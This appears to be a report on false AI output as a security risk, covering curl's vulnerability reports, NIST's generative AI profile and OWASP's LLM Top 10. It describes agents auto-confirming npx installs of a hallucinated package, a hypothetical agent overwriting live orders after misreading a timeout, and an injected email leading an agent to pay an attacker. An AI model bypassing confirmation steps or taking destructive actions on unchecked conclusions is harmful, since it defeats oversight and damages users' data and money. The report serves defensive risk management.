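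The reports then improved, and in April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. About 15% or 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), he called the invented reports "practically gone" and objected to using the word "slop" for reports that are typically accurate. Plans for AI-written vulnerability reports that are based on curl's experience in 2025 therefore address the wrong problem.

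The new problem is the number of real flaws. curl's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg called a record for one release cycle in his weekly email of 9 October 2026. The security company AISLE (2026) says that its AI found 18 of them, and that it has found more than 500 vulnerabilities in over 100 software projects in a year. Later that month, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the team could no longer handle them all in private, so it moved low- and medium-severity reports into public view, where volunteers can help assess them.

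False claims haven't disappeared, but they now tend to concern how serious a flaw is. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl a message disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which partly explains the low figure. The completely wrong finding proposed replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, and the maintainers caught the error.

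A project can screen out reports of invented crashes by requiring a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, and running it before anyone reads the report. Stenberg says that AI tools now often produce good reproducers. The scanner's 45 findings also came with reproducers, but 40 were not vulnerabilities. Running a reproducer can show that curl misbehaves, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could use the fault. AISLE's people do more of this assessment before they submit anything. By the company's account, curl's maintainers accepted 28 of the 29 findings it sent in August, and Stenberg credits the "team of skilled humans" behind them.

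The opposite error, in which a tool wrongly reports that code is safe, is harder to notice because it leaves nothing to investigate. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how AI models that audit code respond to false information from another tool. They gave the models C and C++ functions with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others falsely stated that one was missing.

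The false assurances lowered the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step and showing the model which ones had failed raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. An organisation that chains such tools together should therefore focus its checks on results that report no problem.

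### Agents that act on false output

curl's maintainers could reject the backwards fix because it reached them as a proposal. An agent with permission to change the code might have applied it. Once an agent can act, the time available for catching an error shrinks to the moment between its conclusion and its next command.

The case of one invented package shows how an error can spread without anyone examining it. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced it to 17 October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written "skills", files of instructions that agents load and follow, to a public code repository. At least two included an instruction to run "react-codeshift", a package that didn't exist. Its name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

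Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories. Eriksen, who works at the security company Aikido, then registered the name with an empty package. An unused package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and sites that copy the registry, and then none. This one had about 74 on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions. That is the most likely explanation, although download counts don't show who made the requests. Nobody was harmed, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on those machines.

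Several controls could have stopped this. Whoever published the skills could have looked up the package, and the people who copied the files could have reviewed them as they would review code. Eriksen recommends both. As a last safeguard, npx, the tool that downloads and runs such packages, asks for confirmation before installing anything new, but an agent can answer "yes" itself. A confirmation step works as a control only if a person, or a separate program with its own rules, gives the answer.

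Agents can also draw false conclusions about the system they are working on. Suppose an agent queries a database of orders, the connection times out, and the agent treats the missing reply as an empty table. It then restores last week's backup, which would be a sensible repair if the table were empty but instead overwrites a week of orders. The agent's log may look reasonable, because every step after the initial mistake follows from the one before.

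The best time to stop this is just before the restoration, when an ordinary program can count the rows in the table and refuse to continue if there are any or if it gets no reply. The program shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, which contains the error. The organisation can also make the action reversible by restoring the backup to a new table and keeping the old one until someone has compared them. If the agent's account isn't allowed to overwrite live data, acting on the wrong conclusion produces only an error message.

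Attackers can also cause false outputs by corrupting a model's training data or the sources it looks up. The same controls help here too because, whatever caused the mistake, they test the state of the system and limit the action.

### Model text as untrusted input

Improper output handling, which OWASP lists separately from misinformation, can turn even a correct answer into a security failure. The risk arises because data and instructions are mixed in the same text. A web page contains words and formatting code, a database query contains values and keywords, and a terminal command contains file names and operations. The receiving program separates the data from the instructions using characters such as angle brackets, quotation marks and spaces. If a model's output contains those characters, the program may treat part of the output as an instruction.

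A single space in a model's output can cause a security failure. Suppose a program asks a model which folder to delete, and the model answers "old reports". The program pastes the answer into a terminal command without quotation marks, so the terminal treats the space as a separator and tries to delete two folders, "old" and "reports". The company may have lost its current reports, even though the model's answer was correct and there was no attacker.

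The safe rule is to treat a model's output as untrusted, as web developers have long treated anything a visitor types into a form. The standard defences against untrusted input then apply. Developers are more likely to trust a model's text because it comes from a component they chose and tested, but the model may have taken part of that text from an email or web page that a stranger wrote. Testing can't guarantee that the next output will be harmless, because developers can't list in advance everything a model might produce.

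To protect the browser, the application encodes the model's text before displaying it, replacing characters that have a special meaning with codes that stand for them. For example, "<" becomes "&lt;", which the browser shows as an angle bracket instead of reading it as the start of a command. The right encoding depends on where the text will appear, since text that is safe in the body of a web page may still be dangerous inside a link or a script.

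For databases, the equivalent is a parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance with a gap for the value, for example `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`, and the application sends the model's text separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the query, so the apostrophe in "O'Brien" can't end the value early and turn the rest into a command. Similarly, passing each file name to a terminal command as a separate item, instead of assembling one line of text, would have kept "old reports" in one piece.

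Parameters don't help when the model writes the whole query, as it does in tools that let managers question a database in plain English, because there is no fixed structure to protect. The application can instead run the query through a read-only account limited to the tables the manager is allowed to see. The query then can't delete anything, though the answer may still be wrong.

Schema validation checks that output has the expected form before a program uses it. A refund system might accept only an existing customer number and an amount between £0 and £100. This stops malformed or extreme output, but an £80 refund to the wrong customer passes because its form is valid. To catch that error, the system has to compare the refund with the order record. An approved-package list applies the same principle to install commands by comparing the package name the model produced with a record the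 model can't change.

Least privilege, which means giving each program or agent only the access its task requires, limits the damage when the other defences fail. An agent that had run a malicious "react-codeshift" on a developer's laptop could have exposed every password and key stored there. In an isolated environment with no credentials and no route to the company's network, the same mistake would have exposed little beyond the code the agent was working on.

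## What NIST's generative AI profile asks organisations to do

Read-only accounts and approved-package lists limit the damage a false output can do. To know where it needs these controls, an organisation has to find out which of its systems produce false output, how often, and who relies on it. NIST's generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024) suggests 212 actions for managing the technology's risks. Several would help with hallucination, though NIST lists some of the most useful ones under a different risk.

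### How the profile works

NIST's profile begins by listing twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The four that matter most for false output are Confabulation (hallucination), Information Integrity, Information Security, and Human-AI Configuration, which covers how people work with AI systems, including over-reliance on them.

The profile's actions follow the four functions of NIST's general framework for AI risk. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and what harm it could do. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers acting on the results.

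Each action has a number and one or more tags naming the risks it addresses. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third action under subcategory 2.5 of Measure, and its only tag is Confabulation. NIST doesn't expect any organisation to carry out all 212 actions. Some suit the developers of a model better than the companies that use it, and each organisation chooses according to its uses. Most actions are only a sentence long, so organisations have to work out the practical steps themselves.

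### Confabulation and automation bias

NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models reproduce statistical patterns in their training data. It considers the problem especially relevant to open-ended requests for long answers and to fields where a correct answer depends on context or expertise.

Action MS-2.3-001 suggests considering benchmark results when choosing a model to adapt or to connect to a collection of documents. After the profile was published, Kalai and colleagues argued that most tests reward guessing, so a buyer who follows this action should compare wrong answers and abstentions as well as accuracy.

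NIST's warning about invented reasoning and citations matters most for careful readers, who normally look for the argument or evidence behind a claim they doubt. When a model supplies invented logical steps and a reference in the usual format, its wrong answer becomes more persuasive to these readers, so a reference is not evidence of accuracy until someone has opened it.

NIST's warning that automation bias can worsen confabulation applies even when models improve. As systems become more reliable, people may rely on them too much, or assume that their output is better than work from other sources. NIST gives no figures, but suppose, hypothetically, that a model makes an error in 10% of its reports and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of reports go out wrong. If a better model makes an error in only 4% of its reports, but reviewers have learned to trust it and catch just 40% of the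 errors, 2.4% of reports go out wrong.

Despite this warning, none of the 212 actions mentions automation bias. GV-1.3-001 mentions the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and MP-1.1-003 mentions confirmation bias and groupthink. The closest action is probably MP-3.4-005, which calls for tracking the outcomes of people and AI working together. An organisation could use it to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but NIST doesn't suggest this.

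### Testing how often a system is wrong

MP-2.3-001 asks organisations to compare a system's output with "known ground truth data", meaning answers they already know to be correct. An insurer could take 300 real questions about its policies, have experienced staff agree on the right answers, and then put the questions to the system. Recording false claims, misread documents and abstentions separately makes the results more useful. Staff also have to update the answers when policies change, and keep them out of any documents the system can search so that it can't simply copy them.

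The number of questions matters. In MS-2.5-001, NIST warns against judging a system's performance from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". Its examples include video games and professional licensing exams, which don't guarantee that a system will be reliable in the field concerned. A short demonstration has the same weakness. If a system is wrong on a share p of questions, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen questions all right is

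(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is wrong 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions perfectly, so a perfect score on 20 questions can't rule out an error rate that high with confidence. A perfect score on 300 rules out error rates much above 1%, but only for questions like those in the test.

Real questions may differ from those in the test. NIST notes that laboratory results may not carry over to practice, partly because models are sensitive to how people word their requests. In MS-4.2-002, it therefore asks organisations to evaluate systems in real-world scenarios. The insurer might give the system to a small group of staff for a month, with their usual documents and deadlines, and have a specialist check a random sample of the answers they accepted. Unlike the 300-question test, which covers only the system, this pilot would measure the system and staff together. If 5% of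 the system's test answers are wrong and 4% of the answers accepted in the pilot are wrong, staff review is probably catching few errors.

### Checking individual answers

An average error rate doesn't show whether a particular answer is true. MP-2.3-003 asks organisations to "deploy and document fact-checking techniques", especially when the information comes from several sources or unknown ones. An officer could have checked the West Midlands Police report by listing its factual claims, looking up each one in an independent source, such as a fixture list for the football match, and noting the result. The notes would also have shown the inspectors what the force had checked.

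NIST doesn't specify fact-checking techniques or which claims need checking. Checking every claim in a report may take longer than writing it without AI, so most organisations will have to choose which ones to check. One reasonable approach is to check every claim that could change a decision based on the report, and a random sample of the rest.

In MS-2.5-003, NIST asks organisations to verify sources and citations both before deployment and during later monitoring. A checker needs to establish whether the source exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether the source supports the claim. Software can often check the first, but somebody has to read the source to check the last. Checking only that sources exist would miss substantive errors in citations of real papers, which were common in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's literature reviews. Checks need to continue after deployment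 because the error rate may change when the supplier updates the model or the organisation adds documents.

Invented reasoning is harder to check because there is no source to look up. In GV-4.1-001 and MS-2.9-001, NIST suggests techniques for finding out what an answer depends on. With a counterfactual prompt, a tester changes one fact and asks again. Suppose a model's output attributes a 30-day notice period to clause 8 of a contract. If the tester changes clause 8 to 60 days and the new summary still gives 30, the explanation was wrong. Occlusion is similar, except that the tester deletes part of the input. Gradient-based attribution calculates how strongly each part of the input affects the output, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of an online service usually lack.

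### Recovery, overrides and fallback

In MS-2.6-005, NIST asks organisations to verify that a system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors. The natural way to do this is a drill in which a tester puts a false output, such as a refund to the wrong customer, into a copy of the system. The tester then checks whether anyone notices and whether staff can trace and reverse all its effects.

This action leaves a gap, however, because recovery is supposed to begin when somebody or something detects "security anomalies, threats and impacts". A plausible false answer may cause no anomaly, and by the time anyone detects its impact, the harm has happened. The organisation therefore also needs a way to find errors that look normal, such as rechecking a sample of completed work. Staff could report what they find in the record of errors, near misses and harm that MG-4.3-002 calls for.

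MS-4.2-004 asks organisations to document cases where people or other systems override an AI system's decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions in a month and staff correctly override 10. They caught every error if only 10 decisions were wrong, but just a fifth of the errors if 50 were. The override log would be the same either way, so a low override rate may mean that the system is accurate or that staff are missing errors. To find out which, somebody has to recheck a random sample of the decisions that staff accepted.

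NIST also suggests examining whether overrides are linked to content provenance, the record of where content came from and how it has changed. An organisation worried about hallucination should also record whether the output was false and how the person who overrode it knew.

GV-6.2-006 calls for policies to test and manage fallback arrangements for when a system is unavailable or no longer fit to use. NIST acknowledges that these may include manual processing. If an AI system handles 400 insurance claims a day and the remaining staff can handle 60, then 1,700 claims will be waiting after five days without the system. The insurer needs to decide in advance which claims to process first, and to give staff enough regular practice that they can still do the work.

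Switching to another AI model would be faster, but it is a better fallback for an outage than for a known pattern of errors. The second model may make the same mistakes, as the models in Churilov's tests did with package names.

### Why a search for "Confabulation" misses useful actions

MP-2.3-001, MP-2.3-003, MS-4.2-004 and GV-6.2-006 are tagged only Information Integrity, not Confabulation. A security team that searched the profile for "Confabulation" would find advice on checking citations but miss the advice on fact-checking and on comparing answers with ground truth.

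The pattern holds across the whole document. Many actions have several tags, and five have both of these.

| Function | Actions | Tagged Confabulation | Tagged Information Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 3 | 15 |
| Map | 39 | 0 | 14 |
| Measure | 72 | 10 | 30 |
| Manage | 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 212 | 18 | 73 |

About a third of the profile's actions list Information Integrity as a risk, four times as many as list Confabulation. No actions under the Map function list Confabulation, although Map is where an organisation considers how people will use a system and what could go wrong.

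NIST doesn't explain individual tags, but the profile's history suggests a reason. The public working group that informed the profile focused on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and NIST says the suggested actions mainly address these four priorities. Of the 73 Information Integrity actions, 45 refer to provenance, the origin or lineage of content or data, or "digital content transparency", compared with none of the 18 Confabulation actions.

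The heading of Map subcategory 2.2 concerns a system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its output, so advice on hallucination would fit naturally there. The subcategory's two actions instead concern the system's data sources and its interaction with external networks, and both mention content provenance.

Provenance helps with false output up to a point. A record showing that the invented football match came from an AI search would have given the police commanders a reason to check it and shown the inspectors where it came from. But a provenance record, like a digital signature, can be valid even when the statement is false.

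NIST treats confabulation and information security as separate risks, but it tags six actions with both, including those on real-world evaluation and error recovery. The profile therefore gives security teams a basis for working on false output, even if NIST doesn't classify every wrong answer as a security problem.

### No numbers for errors or for reviewers

NIST asks organisations to set minimum performance thresholds for approving a system (GV-1.3-002) and to retrain or retire models that fall outside defined limits (MG-3.2-009). Organisations choose both the thresholds and the limits, and NIST sets no maximum error rate. An organisation could approve a system that makes errors in a third of its answers and still claim to have followed GV-1.3-002, as long as its threshold allowed that many.

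Leaving the threshold open makes sense because the profile covers every sector, and an error rate that is tolerable for brainstorming product names would be unacceptable for drug doses. NIST also describes the science of AI measurement as generally immature, so little evidence would have supported a universal figure.

The lack of guidance on reviewers' accuracy and time is harder to justify. NIST suggests human review of generated content in several places, such as where models are known to perform poorly (MG-3.2-008). But none of its suggested actions is to measure reviewers' detection rate or to set aside a minimum time for each review. Without the detection rate, an organisation can't estimate how many errors remain after review. Without enough time, reviewers will skim or skip some items. A reviewer who receives 200 summaries a day and needs three minutes to check each one would need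 ten hours, which is more than a normal working day.

NIST could have asked organisations to measure how well human reviewers catch errors, without setting a target. It asks for a similar measurement in MS-2.7-005, which tells organisations to evaluate the rates of false positives and false negatives in content provenance, such as how often a watermark detector misses an AI-generated image. To test reviewers, organisations could plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers find. NIST also doesn't report how much any of its suggested actions reduces false output, so carrying them out shows that an organisation has a process, but not how well it works.

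### The profile in late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to develop the profile. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also records. NIST did not withdraw the profile, which was still available on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* in mid-2026.

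However, NIST is revising the general framework on which the profile depends. According to a notice on the web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. NIST (2026) included this task in a March presentation. The instruction names the framework but not the profile. If NIST applied it to the profile too, the profile's description of confabulation could stay, but its description of Information Integrity and three of the actions would need rewording because they mention misinformation.

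Newer NIST pages say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies to change the term in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies, and agencies don't have to revise earlier documents. The 2024 profile therefore keeps its title, but the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile.

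That profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing security risks, to AI. It is unfinished. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held three working sessions on it in April and May 2026. In the autumn, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

*AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, a law firm's summary (Betancourt, 2026), reports that the draft recommends that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI, and that they can assess AI decisions and respond when AI systems make errors. This goes beyond protecting a model from attackers. But a team that is ready to respond to errors can still miss most of them, so the recommendation doesn't replace measuring how many errors the team catches.

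NIST's planned control overlays are more technical. Each adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. Integrity in Schneier's broad sense would include the accuracy of a model's answers, but the components NIST gives as examples are training and test data, model weights and configuration settings. Controls on these would mainly prevent tampering, which is integrity in the narrow sense. In October 2026 the project's page offered a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft overlay for LLM assistants, so it was too early to tell whether that overlay would cover false answers.

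NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, according to the American National Standards Institute's announcement *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. The method could make it easier to choose the thresholds that the 2024 profile leaves open, since an organisation needs a relevant test before it can set a sensible pass mark.

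NIST's plans for incident response deal with false output most directly. In 2024 NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to security incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. MeriTalk notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs. Part B would give organisations a procedure for such cases without requiring them to classify each one as a cyberattack. Participants in the workshop behind these plans also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A response plan for agents may therefore start too late if it depends on a person noticing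 the error first.

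## How OWASP's risk list treats misinformation

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks its risks, unlike NIST's profile, which lists twelve in no order of priority. A security team with a limited budget can therefore see where false output stands relative to threats such as prompt injection and stolen data. Misinformation is seventh in the August 2026 edition.

OWASP's best-known list covers web applications. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline even though OWASP can't enforce them. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM list in its first 48 hours.

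### From overreliance to misinformation

The LLM list began in spring 2023, when the security executive Steve Wilson was collecting research on flaws in language models. He asked ChatGPT to draft a top 10 in the style of the web list, as he recounts in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. OWASP published the first full edition that August. Version 1.1 followed in October and drew on a team of nearly 500 experts, according to OWASP (2023).

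All three editions have an entry on false output and another on improper output handling.

| Edition | Entry on false output | Place | Entry on unsafe use of output | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Overreliance | 9 | Insecure Output Handling | 2 |
| 2025 | Misinformation | 9 | Improper Output Handling | 5 |
| 2026 | Misinformation | 7 | Improper Output Handling | 10 |

OWASP labels each risk by its position in the list, so a label can change meaning between editions. LLM09 was Misinformation in 2025, but in 2026 it refers to a weakness in the search systems that choose documents for a model. A contract or test report that cites LLM09 therefore needs to give the year.

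OWASP's 2023 entry was titled Overreliance, which is something a user does. In 2025 OWASP renamed it Misinformation, after what the model produces, and demoted overreliance to a "related issue". The 2026 edition puts more weight on what happens after the model produces an error. Its project leads warn, in a passage that Invicti quotes, that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) also quotes them, calling misinformation "a system-level failure" and pointing out that model outputs now drive tool calls and authorise actions.

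Suppose an airline's assistant wrongly tells a passenger that a ticket is refundable. Passengers reasonably expect an airline to know its own rules, so warning them that the assistant makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Air Canada lost a legal case over a similar error. If the assistant can also issue refunds, it could pay one wrongly whether or not the passenger trusts it, so the airline needs the refund program to look up the fare rules before it pays.

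The change is partly in emphasis, since OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM09*, already warned about "people or systems" that trust false output without oversight. A Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM09*, includes an example in which a system without adequate checks and balances misleads its user. The technology has changed more. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a security company, that most LLM applications were chat windows or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents were the norm by 2026.

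OWASP announced a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can use tools, keep memories and trigger consequences elsewhere. The misinformation entry now stresses a danger that falls on the boundary between the two lists. For example, an agent that mistakes a database timeout for an empty table has produced misinformation, and if it then restores an old backup, the agentic list also applies. OWASP advises organisations to read both lists.

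### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Practitioners' votes alone decided the first two editions. For the third, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project then built programs, called classifiers, to sort the records into categories. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort.

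In the final ranking, the vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leads didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work, according to Help Net Security.

Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, while the incident record placed it near the top. This was the widest gap on the list. To see how the weighting treats such a gap, imagine that a risk scores 20 out of 100 with voters and 90 in the incident record. Its combined score is

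0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 90 = 37.5

Equal weights would give 55. The climb from ninth to seventh therefore reflects OWASP's choice of weights as well as the incidents themselves.

### What a count of incidents can show

Invicti calls the two-place rise "probably still conservative". That would follow if the number of recorded incidents measured danger well, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

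OWASP can count an incident only if it becomes public. A flaw usually enters a vulnerability database because someone found it in a product and reported it, while databases of AI harm tend to rely on news coverage. An invented court case makes the news easily because anyone can search for it and fail to find it. A company that loses data to prompt injection may never notice, or may keep the details private. Errors that staff correct without reporting them don't reach the databases either, so public incidents are a poor measure of how often a typical company's AI is wrong.

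The categories also overlap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security blog, describes OWASP's model of an attack as a target with three rings. The outer ring contains the entry points, including prompt injection. The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass an attack on or amplify it, such as improper output handling and excessive agency (giving a model more access or freedom than it needs). Misinformation is one of three final impacts at the centre.

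A single incident can involve prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and an agent then pays the attacker. Someone classifying this incident could reasonably file it under any of the three. Public reports usually describe what went wrong more fully than what caused it, so a count is likely to favour impacts, such as misinformation, over entry points, such as prompt injection. This alone could explain part of misinformation's high position.

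It also isn't obvious what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives 5,000 customers the same wrong refund rule, a database might record one faulty chatbot, one lawsuit or 5,000 errors. A vulnerability database normally lists a flaw once, however many people it affects, so combining it with a database of harms mixes counts of flaws with counts of harms. *genai-incidents*, a separate public dataset, merges duplicate records and lets several incidents refer to the same catalogued vulnerability. Different choices would give different totals for the same events.

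Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure their severity. If 500 wrong answers cost £2,000 each and five data thefts cost £1 million each, the wrong answers are a hundred times as common but do a fifth as much damage. The count also isn't adjusted for how much people use these systems. Ten incidents in a thousand uses would be far more worrying than ten in a billion.

The incident record supports the conclusion that false output causes documented harm often enough for security teams to plan for it. It doesn't establish that misinformation is more dangerous than the risks below it on OWASP's list, or less dangerous than those above. For any one organisation, misinformation's danger depends on what its systems can do with a wrong answer.

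### The opposite gap for prompt injection

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and argues that security teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database.

This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare, if victims failed to notice them, or if the classifiers categorised them by their consequences. Telling these explanations apart would require other evidence, such as how many attempts companies block and how often attacks succeed against poorly defended systems.

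The ranking also seems to depend on more than a weighted average of places in the vote and the incident record. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident record, so its average place would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which was about second in both, would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. Either prompt injection had a large lead in the vote, which a ranking by scores would preserve, or OWASP made some allowance for its low incident count.

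OWASP takes the low count for prompt injection as evidence of good defences, and the high count for misinformation as evidence that practitioners underestimate it. Both readings may be right, but the counts alone can't confirm either. If defences do keep the prompt injection count down, the misinformation count may be high partly because teams have done little to prevent it. Additional security spending might then do more good against misinformation, even though prompt injection ranks six places higher.

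### Measures against misinformation

OWASP lists eight measures in its 2025 entry. Three are mainly technical, three rely on people and two combine both.

| Measure | What OWASP recommends | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Retrieve verified information from trusted databases while the model answers | Technology |
| Model fine-tuning | Adapt the model with further training, or prompt it to reason in steps | Technology |
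| Cross-verification and human oversight | Compare answers with outside sources, and have trained reviewers check critical material | People |
| Automatic validation | Use tools to check key outputs, especially where the stakes are high | Technology |
| Risk communication | Tell users what errors and harms to expect | People |
| Secure coding practices | Keep flaws in suggested code out of finished software | Both |
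| Interface design | Filter content, label AI output and state what the system is for | Both |
| Training and education | Teach users to verify answers independently, with training specific to their field where needed | People |

Several of the measures that rely on people assume that someone reads the output. Labels and training don't help when refund software receives the answer directly. The 2026 definition also covers automated workflows and agents' actions, so organisations that follow it need to put more effort into technical checks or have a person approve actions beforehand.

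Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 recommendations include grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. An outdated source, such as an airline's old refund policy, may be genuine and still produce a wrong answer. Checking claims first matters because correcting an error after a payment may not recover the money.

A model that checks its own claim may repeat the mistake, so Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the software company Liquibase, argues in ReversingLabs that checks on agents that interact with live systems must happen outside the model. SecureFlag recommends checking the details, the authorisation and the current state of the record against an authoritative source before any refund, deletion or change of permissions.

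The 2023 entry suggested comparing several answers, from one model or from different ones, and discarding inconsistent ones. This can catch a guess that changes from one answer to the next, but not an invented package name that recurs across attempts and models.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, worries that companies will respond to the 2026 edition by adding one approval step after another. He told ReversingLabs that an agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt. That approach suits mistakes that are easy to reverse, such as a mislabelled support ticket, but for a payment or a deleted record, feedback arrives too late to prevent the harm, and a check beforehand is worth the delay.

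### Improper output handling at the bottom of the list

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the 2026 list, even though OWASP widened its scope. The entry now covers terminals and code editors that process control sequences, strings of characters that can change what appears on the screen. It also covers chat windows that automatically load an image or other resource from an address in the model's answer. If an attacker can influence that address, loading it may send private data to the attacker's server.

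The wider entry also includes insecure code from coding assistants, according to Respan. In 2025, OWASP used unsafe code as an example of misinformation. OWASP generally classes wrong output as misinformation, and output that a program uses unsafely as improper output handling. Insecure code can be both, so a company that compares its incidents across editions may find that some have changed category.

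Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent. His explanation fits excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation, which all climbed. It is less convincing for hidden context exposure and weaknesses in vector search, which each fell one place but still ranked above output handling. Pasting a model's text straight into terminal commands is no safer now than it was when output handling ranked fifth.

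## What national cyber security agencies and EU law ask for

NIST and OWASP leave most decisions about false output to each organisation, but national cyber security agencies are often more direct. Some tell staff to check AI output, and others tell organisations not to use AI for certain jobs. The newer guidance is mostly about designing systems so that a false answer does little damage. The European Union has also written human oversight into law, although the main duties won't apply until December 2027.

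### Telling staff to check

In ITSAP.00.041, an introduction to generative AI, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that outputs can be wrong, biased or meaningless. It tells readers to analyse AI content before acting on it and to check the facts against credible sources. The fact-checking advice appears among its measures for individuals. It asks organisations to have a diverse team review outputs for bias, but not for factual errors.

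The New Zealand government's *Misinformation, hallucinations and GenAI*, written for public servants, tells agencies to teach staff never to treat generated content as authoritative. In one example, an official uses AI to learn about an unfamiliar policy topic and gets an answer that looks robust. The official should still check that the cited sources are legitimate and appropriate, compare the answer with credible sources and experts, and tell a manager about the tool. Nothing should go to the public until someone has verified and approved it, and the published version should disclose the use of AI so that people can challenge it.

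People are least able to spot errors in subjects they don't know, and consulting an expert or an independent source makes up for that. New Zealand also suggests instructing the model to answer "I do not know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues' experiment suggests that such instructions help, but that the model still guesses too often.

The UK's NCSC adds that these tools are often gullible when responding to leading questions. Someone who asks "What trouble did these supporters cause at their last match in Britain?" assumes that there was a match and that the supporters caused trouble, and the model may invent both. Anyone checking the answer therefore needs to check the question too.

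None of these three agencies says how long a check should take or how an employer could tell whether staff are doing it well. The NCSC's view that the burden of safe use shouldn't fall on individual users is also hard to reconcile with advice that consists mainly of telling users to be careful.

### Restricting what AI does

An organisation can avoid some checks by not using AI for the task. NCSC Ireland's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (June 2023) recommended that departments block generative AI by default and allow it only for an approved business need. Staff weren't to use it until their department had assessed the risks, written a policy and taught them to use it safely. Even then, they weren't to rely on it to draft government policy directly or use it to answer representations to ministers.

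NCSC Ireland was as concerned about confidentiality as about accuracy. It expected that AI companies would train future models on whatever civil servants typed, and a question alone could embarrass a department. It left human oversight and ethics to guidance that other departments were preparing. Its advice suits the public chatbots of 2023 better than the business versions it already recommended for official work.

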